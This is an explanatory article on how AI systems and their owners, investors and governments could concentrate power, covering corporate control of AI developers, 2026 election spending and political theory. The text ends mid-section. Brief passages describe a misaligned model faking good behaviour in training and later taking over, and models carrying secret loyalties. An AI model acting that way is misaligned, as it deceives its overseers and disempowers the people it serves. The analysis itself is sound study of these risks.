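# Concentration of power through AI systems and their human backers, and the risk of conflict over who controls them

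## What concentration of power through AI means

In a concentration of power through artificial intelligence (AI), a few people directing very capable AI systems would be able to make decisions for everyone else, and nobody could stop them. Rulers, generals and company heads have always depended on other people to carry out their orders, and those people could refuse, stall or leave. AI systems that do the same work might remove that dependence. The subject also includes the conflicts that could break out among people who want to prevent this or who want the control for themselves.

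A modern AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical values called parameters. Developers train a model by running it on huge quantities of data and adjusting the parameters until it performs well. Frontier AI means the most capable systems at a given time. Training and running these systems takes compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them. Many developers keep the parameters on their own servers and sell access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the model, and nobody can recall the copies. A misaligned AI pursues goals that its makers and users did not intend. A system's operator decides day to day what it does. Its backers are the people and organisations whose money, work, authority or support it depends on, and who gain from its success.

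### Power, and when its concentration is extreme

Most definitions of power in this field go back to German sociology. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber (1922) defined power as the likelihood that someone in a social relationship can get their way against resistance, whatever that likelihood rests on. He distinguished power from authority, which exists only where a command will probably be obeyed. A big bank that can force other banks into a cartel has power over them, but it has authority only if they follow its orders simply because they are orders.

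Adapting Weber, Stead and Hobbs define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even against resistance, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, a framework published by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in June 2026. This definition covers both *power to* (a capacity to bring things about) and *power over* (a relation between two parties), which philosophers separate. *Automatic Authorities* (2024) applies the distinction to AI, using the example of software that lets unskilled people make attractive illustrations. Such software increases what its users can do and may deprive skilled artists of their living, but it doesn't put anyone under another person's command. Concern about extreme concentration is mainly about power over others.

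Stead and Hobbs call a concentration of power extreme only when it meets three conditions. First, AI must enable a single actor or small group to acquire the power, which may be economic, political, military or epistemic (control over what people know and believe). Second, the actor must use it to severely disempower a majority of people. Third, the disempowerment must become entrenched, so that it sustains itself and "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed".

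The first case is a cloud company that rents out most of the world's AI compute. This is plausible: by Stead and Hobbs's figures, Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control more than two-thirds of global AI compute, Nvidia had 83 per cent of the market for AI chips by value in early 2026, and Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced semiconductors. A dominant cloud company has power in Weber's sense because it can impose terms its customers dislike. It does not meet the definition while those customers can still sue it, regulate it or, with difficulty, leave. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), a study of human rights in the European Union, offers a practical test: concentrated power is most problematic where the people affected cannot understand a decision, negotiate conditions, change providers or obtain a review. The company would meet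 the definition if governments could no longer function without its systems and it could withdraw them at will. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a future in which AI companies can do roughly this, denying a country access in the equivalent of a national strike.

Suppose a president has an automated army whose AI systems obey the president personally, whatever the law says (a singular loyalty). The president has gained power, and most people in the country have lost some as soon as soldiers can no longer refuse to fire. They may have lost it even before anyone gives such an order, because officials who know that the president would win have good reason to comply. But Stead and Hobbs also write of *global* disempowerment, which control of one country doesn't amount to. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the researcher Rose Hadshar for the career advice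 organisation 80,000 Hours, makes the same distinction, because no single government today makes all the important decisions and seizing one is therefore at most a large step. Hadshar singles out the United States and China, where a seizure could lead to world dominance if the country also led in AI. The president of a small state would be a dictator with an unusually dependable army, but a foreign supplier of chips or software might still have some control over that army.

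An open-weight model with a billion users concentrates the least power of these cases, even though it has the most users. Its developer cannot raise the price, cut anyone off or recall the copies, so popularity alone gives the developer little power over the users. Power could still become concentrated in two ways. The model could have a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition to serve someone other than the user, which every copy would carry. Serving a billion people also takes so much compute that most of them would probably reach the model through a few hosting companies, which would raise the same problem as the dominant cloud company.

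### Market share, inequality and rogue AI

Ordinary market concentration refers to how sales are divided among firms. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 per cent of business use of language models through programming interfaces. It warns of correlated failure, since a fault in one service could affect many companies at once. A high market share is good evidence that customers depend on a firm but weak evidence of the firm's control, because it can still answer to courts and lose customers to a rival next year.

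Inequality is also distinct from concentration of power. The world today is very unequal but still has many centres of power. The 80,000 Hours profile reports that over 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, while the three richest men are worth around $1 trillion. It also reports that no country earns more than a quarter of world income, that Walmart, the company with the largest revenue, takes in about 0.6 per cent of it, and that over two billion people live in electoral democracies. Conversely, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) notes that material prosperity could coexist with permanent disempowerment, which it defines as the lasting loss of meaningful influence over civilisation's course, with no realistic way to restore it.

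In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. Power centralisation was among the five risks rated most severe. The experts put its chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 above 10 per cent even with pragmatic precautions, and they did the same for inequality and unemployment. These figures are weaker evidence about extreme concentration than they seem, because a financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, and a loss of that size can happen without anyone taking control of the world.

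An AI acting alone could also seize power. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews scenarios in which a misaligned model fakes good behaviour during training, wins human trust and later takes over, at the expense of its own developers, among others. When humans concentrate power through AI, by contrast, the AI may be dangerous because it does exactly what its operator wants. Carvalho argues that it matters both whether humans control the AI and who controls those humans.

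Hadshar grants in the profile that many scenarios contain elements of both AI takeover and human power grabs, and reports in a forum post, *New 80k problem profile*, that some people in the field don't find the distinction particularly meaningful. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. Making an AI reliably obedient helps against a rogue system but does nothing, on its own, about a tyrant who gives it orders. Misalignment can even deter people from staging a coup with an AI, if they suspect it might turn on them.

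### Why the unit is a system plus its backers

The power in question belongs to an AI model and its backers together. A frontier model needs money, chips, electricity and legal permission to operate, and without the model its owners are an ordinary company or ministry. Weber observed that ruling a large number of people normally requires a staff, which obeys out of some mixture of custom, advantage, personal attachment and belief in the ruler's right to rule. AI could replace much of that staff, but the ruler would still depend on other people, such as investors, chip suppliers and loyal users. Whether anyone can check the ruler depends largely on them. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) reaches a similar position from the study of infrastructure, and locates power in control over finance, supply chains, standards and cloud platforms as well as in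 ownership of models.

*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) instead counts AI itself as a fourth centre of power, beside the state, enterprises and the people. This view fits a misaligned system that has escaped its operators' control, but it is misleading for a system that is following orders, because it draws attention away from whoever gave them.

The system still belongs in the unit, because models do not behave like neutral tools. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones, on 576 requests for help with shifting power. In one request, a newly qualified academic wants a post that would let its holder alone decide a national archive's licensing terms, replacing a vote by all its contributors. The models refused 3.1 per cent of requests in which the user gained power and nobody lost any, 14.5 per cent of those in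 which someone else lost power and the user gained none, and 23.6 per cent of those in which the user took power from another party. Within this last group, they refused 13.8 per cent of requests when the loser was an individual and 41.3 per cent when it was a whole society.

The systems refuse some of these requests, but average refusal rates ranged from 1.0 to 35.1 per cent depending on the model. A determined user could therefore switch to a model that refuses less often, and an operator who controls the training could presumably remove the refusals altogether. The test covered only first replies to single messages, with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off, and none of the requests mentioned illegal means.

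### The argument in six steps

The case that AI could produce extreme concentration, and conflict along with it, has six steps.

1. AI can do work that now takes many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and running Amazon takes 1.5 million. The 80,000 Hours profile argues that AI workforces could take on undertakings of that size.
2. A few people direct the best systems. Frontier models are expensive (one estimate for training xAI's Grok 4 is $480 million), and companies already use some models internally without releasing them. If AI also speeds up AI research, the leader could pull further ahead.
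3. Those few can then act without wide cooperation. They no longer have to convince a large staff that a project is good, or at least tolerable.
4. Existing checks rest on that cooperation. Heads of state have needed generals and senior officials who could turn on them, and company heads have needed boards and executives. Ordinary people have had their labour to withhold.
5. The holders of power can entrench themselves. Stead and Hobbs point out that a leader's death or a slow change in a society's values has often ended a regime, whereas values built into AI systems could outlast both. A society might also come to depend on the systems too heavily to switch them off.
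6. Others foresee all this and try to stop the leaders or to take control first. The profile calls the result a "scramble for power", and the fear behind it can turn a dispute into a conflict.

Some steps in this pathway have stronger evidence than others. AI doing skilled work and a few companies owning most of the compute are already observable. The claim that checks on power depend on cooperation is about history, while entrenchment is a forecast. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that in arguments like this one, evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole pathway. Hadshar lists several ways the pathway could fail: AI may hit a ceiling in abilities such as persuasion, automated research may yield only a small lead, and people who hold power now, including voters and the press, will fight to keep it if they can tell what is going on. The last step is unusual because it requires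 only belief. If enough powerful people expect the winner to take everything, they may act on that expectation even if it is wrong.

The 80,000 Hours profile names three routes by which control over AI could turn into control over people. The first is a power grab, in which someone uses AI to seize an existing institution, for example through a military coup with automated forces. The second is economic and requires no seizure. One company or country might grow so rich that it can ignore institutions, or a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies might lose its financial reason to look after its citizens. The third is epistemic interference, which weakens most people's ability to understand what is happening and to organise against it. Secrecy, speed, and AI advisers slightly biased towards their makers could all contribute.

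The profile combines them in a fictional scenario. A company called Apex AI supplies the AI advisers for a government council that oversees all American AI development. By 2035 its executives could seize the council but don't need to, because every briefing the members read has passed through Apex's systems. A law against coups would not cover this kind of control. Hadshar regards interference with knowledge as the least studied route, and reports in the *New 80k problem profile* post that people in the field disagree even about how many people count as "few". Some worry about one person or a handful in charge, while others also worry about hundreds or thousands with unchecked power.

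### From de Garis to 2026

Fear of a war over AI predates today's AI systems. *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, a mailing-list summary from August 1997, describes such a forecast by Hugo de Garis, an Australian AI researcher. He set it out in full in *The Artilect War*, a 2008 conference paper. He predicted that humanity would split over whether to build "artilects", machines trillions of trillions of times more capable than humans. Cosmists would want to build them, Terrans would fear being exterminated by them, and a third camp, the Cyborgs, would want to become artilects themselves. As household robots grew smarter, alarm would turn to panic, and people would assassinate the heads of AI companies and set fire to robot factories. The Terrans would know that they had to strike before the machines existed, the Cosmists would prepare for the attack, and the war would kill billions late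 in the twenty-first century.

The predicted death toll is the weakest part of De Garis's argument, because he extrapolated it from the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars. His reasoning about timing holds up better, because a side that expects to be helpless later has a motive to attack now, whatever it is afraid of. The object of that fear has since changed. De Garis's factions fight over whether the machines should exist, and hardly at all over who would give them orders.

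Later work focused on that second question. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warned that persuasion, surveillance and autonomous weapons could let small groups lock in their control over society, perhaps permanently. In January 2025 Carvalho wrote that the pressing problem was "Humans vs Humans in the wake of AI", and later that year Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar published a study of how a small group could use AI to seize power. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, published an essay on the dangers of powerful AI in January 2026, and The Decoder reported that his main concern about autonomous weapons was too few "fingers on the button". By June, Stead and Hobbs had described a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War as a warning shot. Researchers have only just begun to measure the problem, and in October 2026 Martorell and colleagues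 still described the research on people who use AI to seek power as largely theoretical.

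## Owners, investors, operators and supporters of AI systems

The backers of a frontier AI system fall into six groups: founders and their boards, investors, suppliers of chips and cloud computing, staff, governments, and users. Each group provides something the system needs, so each could in principle restrain the people in charge by withholding it. In practice, a backer's ability to do this depends on how much the backer would lose and how easily the company could find a replacement.

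### What each backer can grant or withhold

Founders and chief executives are usually the operators too. They decide what the company builds, whom it serves and which requests it turns down. Success makes them rich, but some seem to care more about staying in control. The seven co-founders of Anthropic have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes voting rules that would let each of them keep a say over the company even after giving away 98 per cent.

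A board can dismiss a chief executive, but the dismissal lasts only if the company's other backers accept it. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman was back within five days.

Investors matter most while a company cannot fund itself. According to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*, OpenAI expects about $36 billion of revenue in 2026 and projects a cash shortfall of nearly $280 billion between 2026 and 2030, so it will need to keep raising money from investors for years. Anthropic depends less on new investment. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calculates that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion left, even before its initial public offering (IPO) in November 2026. Money that investors have already handed over gives them little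 influence unless it came with votes, but it does give them a share of the gains. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, the two companies had put roughly $51 billion into Anthropic by the IPO and held stakes worth over $300 billion.

Google and Amazon rent chips to Anthropic, resell its models for a fee and sell rival models of their own. Lichtenberg reports that sales through cloud marketplaces brought in about 44 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023. Either company could quietly slow Anthropic down by giving its own projects the chips first, a risk Anthropic names in its prospectus. But cutting Anthropic off altogether would be expensive, because it has promised to pay Google at least $121.3 billion by July 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036, whether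 or not it uses the capacity.

Staff can refuse a task, resign, or tell outsiders what they have seen. They usually hold shares or options, so they profit when the company succeeds and may lose money by leaving early. Their objections can still change a founder's mind. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million political donation in 2026 after employees objected. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* calls the pushback massive.

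Governments can buy from AI companies, license them, prosecute them and forbid what they do. Of these powers, buying gives governments the least influence over the largest companies. OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon in 2025 worth up to $200 million, according to a Bloomberg column by Gautam Mukunda. Even if the Pentagon spent all of that in one year, it would be less than 1 per cent of the revenue OpenAI expects for 2026. The law gives governments much more leverage, because a company cannot go elsewhere for permission to operate. Governments gain military and administrative capabilities from these companies that they cannot easily build themselves. But a developer can refuse a government, as Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War shows.

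Users contribute fees and data. The Contrarian's *The Triple Threat of Big AI* argues that models learn something from every conversation, so the company with the most users improves its models fastest. One user leaving makes no difference. Many would have to leave together, which is harder if they have grown attached to a particular model. Users get cheap skilled help but have no say in how operators run the system. They have more influence as voters, and many of them used that influence in 2026.

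### Who formally controls the leading developers

Formal control of a company comes from the power to choose its directors and decide shareholder votes. At each of the four best-known American AI developers, a small number of people hold that power.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In October 2025 the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. SmartAsset reports that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and that Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent of the company immediately afterwards. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, so Microsoft's share has probably fallen. In June the company confidentially filed for an IPO but had not decided on the timing (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut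 while weighing private-company advantages*). Altman has since suggested that a listing is unlikely before 2027.

The foundation's control may be less secure than it looks, and it appears safest while investors don't object to it. The October 2025 restructuring rests on an agreement with state attorneys general. One critic told Fortune (2026) that if this structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price, OpenAI might well ask the attorneys general to modify it.

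Anthropic's arrangement is the most elaborate. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States, sets out five classes of stock:

- Class A is for the public. It carries one vote per share, but all Class A shares together can never hold more than 49.9 per cent of the vote.
- Class F is a single share with 50.1 per cent of the vote and no claim on profits. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds it.
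- Class T is a single share belonging to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. It lets them elect and remove a majority of the board.
- Class E gives employees other than the founders a vote on a few limited matters.
- Class N has the same financial rights as Class A but almost no votes. Amazon and Google hold their stakes in this form.

The trust can formally outvote the founders on the board, but Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule it if the employees side with them. He expects the founders to run the company more or less indefinitely. Their control depends on agreement among themselves. Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Lichtenberg explains that if most of them cannot agree, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the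 public's, and that the share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining. Public shareholders would therefore gain a decisive say only if the founders fell out or left. The trust would still choose most of the directors. Its four current members include the head of a national security think tank and Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

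Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns Google DeepMind outright, and Elon Musk's xAI is now part of the rocket company SpaceX. Neither Alphabet nor SpaceX answers to a nonprofit or a trust that can replace its directors. Alphabet's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have for years held a majority of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. SpaceX has two classes of shares, which give Musk significant voting power, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*.

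### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk co-founded OpenAI and was one of its main early donors. In 2017 the founders concluded that they would need far more money than donations could bring in, and they began negotiating over a for-profit company and who would run it. They discussed power with unusual frankness in emails that became public during Musk's later lawsuit. In September 2017 the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. He told Musk that the proposed terms offered him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) Musk had feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create a dictatorship with such a system. Sutskever shared that fear, but he said it would also be a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator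 if he chose. He also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him.

Musk answered that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to keeping it a nonprofit, and he left its board in early 2018. The others raised the money elsewhere, mainly from Microsoft. A donor's influence comes mainly from being able to withhold future donations, and Musk lost that influence as soon as another backer could replace him.

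Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, after founding xAI, a direct competitor. He argued that Altman and Brockman had broken a promise to keep OpenAI a charity and enriched themselves in the process. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) puts his demand at up to $134 billion, while The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* gives $150 billion. He also wanted the court to remove Altman from the leadership and undo the 2025 restructuring. If he had won, one former backer would have forced out the management of an $852 billion company.

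OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk's donations had no conditions attached and that the company had needed to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. They also argued that Musk had proposed a for-profit OpenAI on the condition that he kept control. By their account, both sides had been willing to give up the nonprofit but disagreed about who would control its replacement.

In May 2026 a nine-person jury in Oakland rejected all of Musk's claims after deliberating for about two hours, and the judge accepted the verdict immediately. The jury decided only that he had sued too late. The time limit was three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk testified that he did not understand the full extent of OpenAI's transformation until 2023, while OpenAI argued that someone so close to the company should have known much earlier. Musk called the verdict a "calendar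 technicality" and announced an appeal.

He has a point, because no jury has ruled on whether the people running an AI charity may turn it into a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The verdict leaves that question to the state attorneys general, who can act for the public in disputes over charities. The case also shows that litigation is a poor check between backers, because the suit came about seven years after the emails and the plaintiff stood to gain commercially from winning. A second case between the same rivals also failed. According to the South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), the judge found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced one of its engineers to steal secrets.

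### Money in the 2026 midterm elections

AI companies' backers also fought each other in the American congressional elections of November 2026, mostly through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state AI laws. Its largest donors include Brockman and his wife Anna, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. Public First, which started a few months later to oppose it, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that none of the money be spent on elections, as Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

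Estimates of the total differ. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker that counted $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. NDTV Profit reports more than $63 million from Public First, by the group's own numbers, and at least $54 million from Leading the Future, a total of about $117 million. The higher figure probably includes spending outside congressional races, such as the $2 million that Leading the Future spent on the Florida governor's race. Musk's personal spending, at more than $445 million, is far larger than either total.

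The most expensive fight was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district in June. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent about $8 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who also supported AI regulation. Lasher had campaigned on AI safety and, as Mukunda notes, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, which the industry opposed.

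Mukunda argues that the money may have worked anyway, because every American politician now knows the industry will spend millions against a candidate it dislikes. The November results seem to contradict this. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote two of the most far-reaching state AI laws, both won seats in the House with Public First's help. By election day, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do more harm than good. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress will fear those voters much more than pro-AI spending. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

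Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, with two races still uncalled when NDTV Profit published its count, compared with ten of Public First's 17. But Leading the Future had favoured safe seats, where most of its candidates would have won without it. Sledge found that AI super PACs had put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general election races. In Leading the Future's biggest attempt to win a competitive race, two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, whose opponent nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler note in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that she lost in a state Donald Trump had carried by 18 points two years earlier. Musk did no better in Texas, where he spent roughly $224 million and Democrats won nearly all the statewide races.

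Some successful candidates gave their donors little in return. Byron Donalds, whom Leading the Future backed for governor of Florida, later endorsed state AI regulation.

The money could still be useful for blocking laws, which takes far less support than passing them. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out after the election that no AI regulation can pass without 60 votes in the Senate. A network that cannot decide elections may still find 41 senators to block a vote, which would be enough for companies that mainly want to avoid regulation.

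### When backers act together

The backers have strong financial reasons to protect one another. Suppliers and rivals, including Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and the chipmakers AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC, bought $26 billion of Anthropic stock in a private placement at the IPO price. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic will pay Musk's SpaceX up to $120.5 billion for computing power under agreements that run into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. SpaceX therefore depends on Anthropic for income while competing with it for customers. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments to all its suppliers at roughly $800 billion, and the suppliers will be paid only if Anthropic keeps growing.

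These ties do not give investors joint control. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, so they cannot outvote its founders. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such deals when she led the US Federal Trade Commission, said in November that these investments create deep conflicts of interest. A cloud company learns about a rival's prices and may use that information.

The backers seem most likely to unite against a threat to the whole industry, such as a ban on new data centres or a collapse in investment, and to divide over anything that helps one company at another's expense. The election spending fits this pattern. Both networks promoted AI as a technology, but they disagreed about whether states should be free to regulate it. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* identifies this as the central dispute. A company that already takes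 expensive precautions loses less from strict rules than a competitor that does not, so both principle and commercial interest may have influenced which side a donor took. Leading the Future's own backers were also divided. Ron Conway, its only named Democratic funder, distanced himself from it in October and said he would not give again.

People within the AI companies also disagree. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and accused both of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. He left two months before he would have received his shares, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that about 100 million people saw his posts. His main fear was that the systems would kill people, not that someone would use them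 to rule. But he also objected to who was making the decision, and said that such a gamble should not start in a private company's internal chat.

Coxon said that many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood the stakes but felt compelled to continue because someone less careful might otherwise get there first (The Free Press Journal, *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, unless regulation became stronger or the companies slowed down together. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put it at 70 per cent.

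The protest did Anthropic no visible commercial harm. Ten weeks later its shares rose more than 34 per cent on their first day of trading. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Amodei promised that day that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, and that it would "not bend to either business or political pressure". Mowshowitz, however, had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic will slow frontier development only if the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to automate AI development. A resignation can inform the public, but the company can replace one researcher, and most of those who agreed with Coxon stayed. The researchers Sharma and Monalisa argue in the Indian Express that the public should not have to depend on an employee speaking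 out to learn that something may be seriously wrong.

### Can a divided industry concentrate power?

Competition between AI companies offers some protection against the concentration of power. The companies sue each other, fund opposing candidates and recruit each other's staff, so anyone who tried to abuse a strong position might face well-funded rivals eager to stop them. Competition also gives backers somewhere else to go. Coxon had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, and a customer who dislikes one company's terms can buy from another.

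Mukunda grants that no company has monopolised AI, but he argues that the companies' valuations make sense only if one of them eventually does. He says that such a company could become the most powerful in history. If none gains a monopoly, he argues, they will keep competing for power with each other and with governments, which could make matters worse. His argument from valuations is too strong, since several firms can earn large profits in the same market for decades. Even so, a market with many competitors can end up with only one, so the number of rivals today is a poor guide to how many there will be later.

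The Contrarian's essay, written during the Musk trial, similarly argues that the costs of data centres, researchers and user data favour the largest companies, so AI would tend towards monopoly whichever billionaire won in court. It also gives a counterexample, the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in early 2025 released a model that nearly matched the leading American models at a reported tenth of the training cost. A newcomer could still catch up at that point, so the reply to the objection is only as strong as the argument that this will stop being possible.

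Rivalry might hasten the concentration of power it is supposed to prevent. Each company's leaders can reason that slowing down would only hand the lead to someone worse, which was Coxon's account of Anthropic. Rivalry between companies also does not spread power within them. Seven founders and a few trustees hold the decisive votes at Anthropic, Page and Brin hold them at Alphabet, Musk has great influence at SpaceX, and the directors of a foundation control OpenAI. If one of these companies pulled far enough ahead, its leaders would not need to merge with the others or win them over. Other companies and the public could restrain those leaders only by withholding something the leading company still needed.

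## What happens when the powerful need fewer people

Rulers and owners depend on soldiers, officials, workers and taxpayers, which may be a large part of why they share money and rights with everyone else. If so, automation could weaken their reason for sharing even without anyone trying to seize power. Political scientists have described this dependence mainly through selectorate theory, which looks at the supporters a ruler has to reward, and the theory of democracy as a concession to crowds that rulers fear.

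### Supporters a ruler has to pay

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out selectorate theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They assume that leaders want above all to stay in office. The selectorate is everyone with some formal say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader must keep to stay in power. The coalition may be millions of voters in a democracy, or a few generals, party bosses and relatives in a dictatorship. The theory also covers companies, where the coalition might be a handful of directors and large shareholders.

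Leaders can reward their coalition with private goods, which only its members receive, or public goods, which benefit everyone. Suppose a country has 1,000 people and its ruler has 60 units of money. The ruler could spend it all on clean water, which is worth 1 unit to each person, or share it among the coalition. In a coalition of 100, each member's share would be 0.6 units, so the members prefer the water. In a coalition of 10, each share would be 6 units, so they prefer the money. The preference changes at a coalition of 60, which is the cost of the water divided by its value to each person. Members of the small coalition need not be greedier than members of the large one, but they prefer 60 units of money for themselves to water worth 1,000 units to the whole country.

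The size of the selectorate also affects how much the ruler must pay supporters. Someone who deserts the ruler for a challenger may not get a place in the challenger's coalition. If the challenger needs only 10 supporters and could pick any of the 1,000, a deserter's chance of being picked is about 1 in 100. Supporters this easy to replace will stay loyal for less money, so the ruler can keep more of it.

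AI would shrink the winning coalition only if it replaced people whose refusal to cooperate could bring the ruler down. A dictator who replaced waiters with robots would still need the same generals, but replacing police officers, tax inspectors and censors could shrink the coalition, because a regime can fall when enough of them stop work.

By the same arithmetic, automation could also help ordinary people in two ways. First, the few people still needed might be very hard to replace. If only ten engineers can keep the ruler's systems running, each can demand high pay, and together they could remove the ruler. Second, AI could make public goods cheaper. If the water cost 6 units instead of 60, each member of a coalition of 10 would get only 0.6 units from sharing the money, so the coalition would choose the water. This works for things the coalition wants for itself and cannot easily buy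 privately, but not for a free press or independent courts, which a ruler may consider dangerous however little they cost.

### Crowds a ruler has to fear

People outside the coalition can still revolt. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) uses this threat to explain why nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to people who would then tax them. In the paper's model, the poor have no political power and would normally lose more from a revolution than they would gain. Occasionally a crisis reduces what they would lose, and the threat becomes real. Cochrane's *Thought Provokers* quotes a later book by Acemoglu and Robinson on the elite's options, which are to make concessions, use repression, or give up power and democratise.

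Handing out money may not be enough, because everyone knows that the elite will have no reason to go on paying once the crisis passes. If crises come one year in ten, the poor can expect money only that often. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that would suit both sides fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep it later. Extending the vote solves the problem by giving the poor a say over taxes in the quiet years as well. Oddly, the model also implies that if the threat of revolt were constant, nobody would need democracy to guarantee the payments, because the elite would always have a reason to make them.

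Some of the history fits. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* points out that after revolutions broke out in France and parts of Germany in 1848, democratic reforms followed in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands. The timing alone doesn't prove that fear of revolution caused the reforms, since democratic ideas were spreading as well. Elites could also sometimes delay democracy without giving up power. *Dictatorship, Democratization, and Trade Policy* argues that the British and Prussian elites did this by making concessions on trade.

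Advanced AI could alter this bargain. Surveillance and automated policing could deter revolt even during a crisis, and strikes would lose their force once nobody needed the strikers' labor. An elite in that position would have no reason to extend the vote. Most of the countries leading in AI, apart from China, already have elections, so the question there is whether voters could keep them. Acemoglu and Robinson note in *Theory of Political Transitions* that many military coups in Latin America were aimed at reducing redistribution. Elites who have granted democracy may therefore try to take it back when the balance of force shifts in their favor.

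### Gradual disempowerment and the intelligence curse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this reasoning from rulers to the whole of society. Its starting point is that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting. The systems also depend on human work and thought, so they tend to break down if they neglect people too badly. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to underestimate because nobody has ever lived in a society without it.

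The argument then runs as follows:

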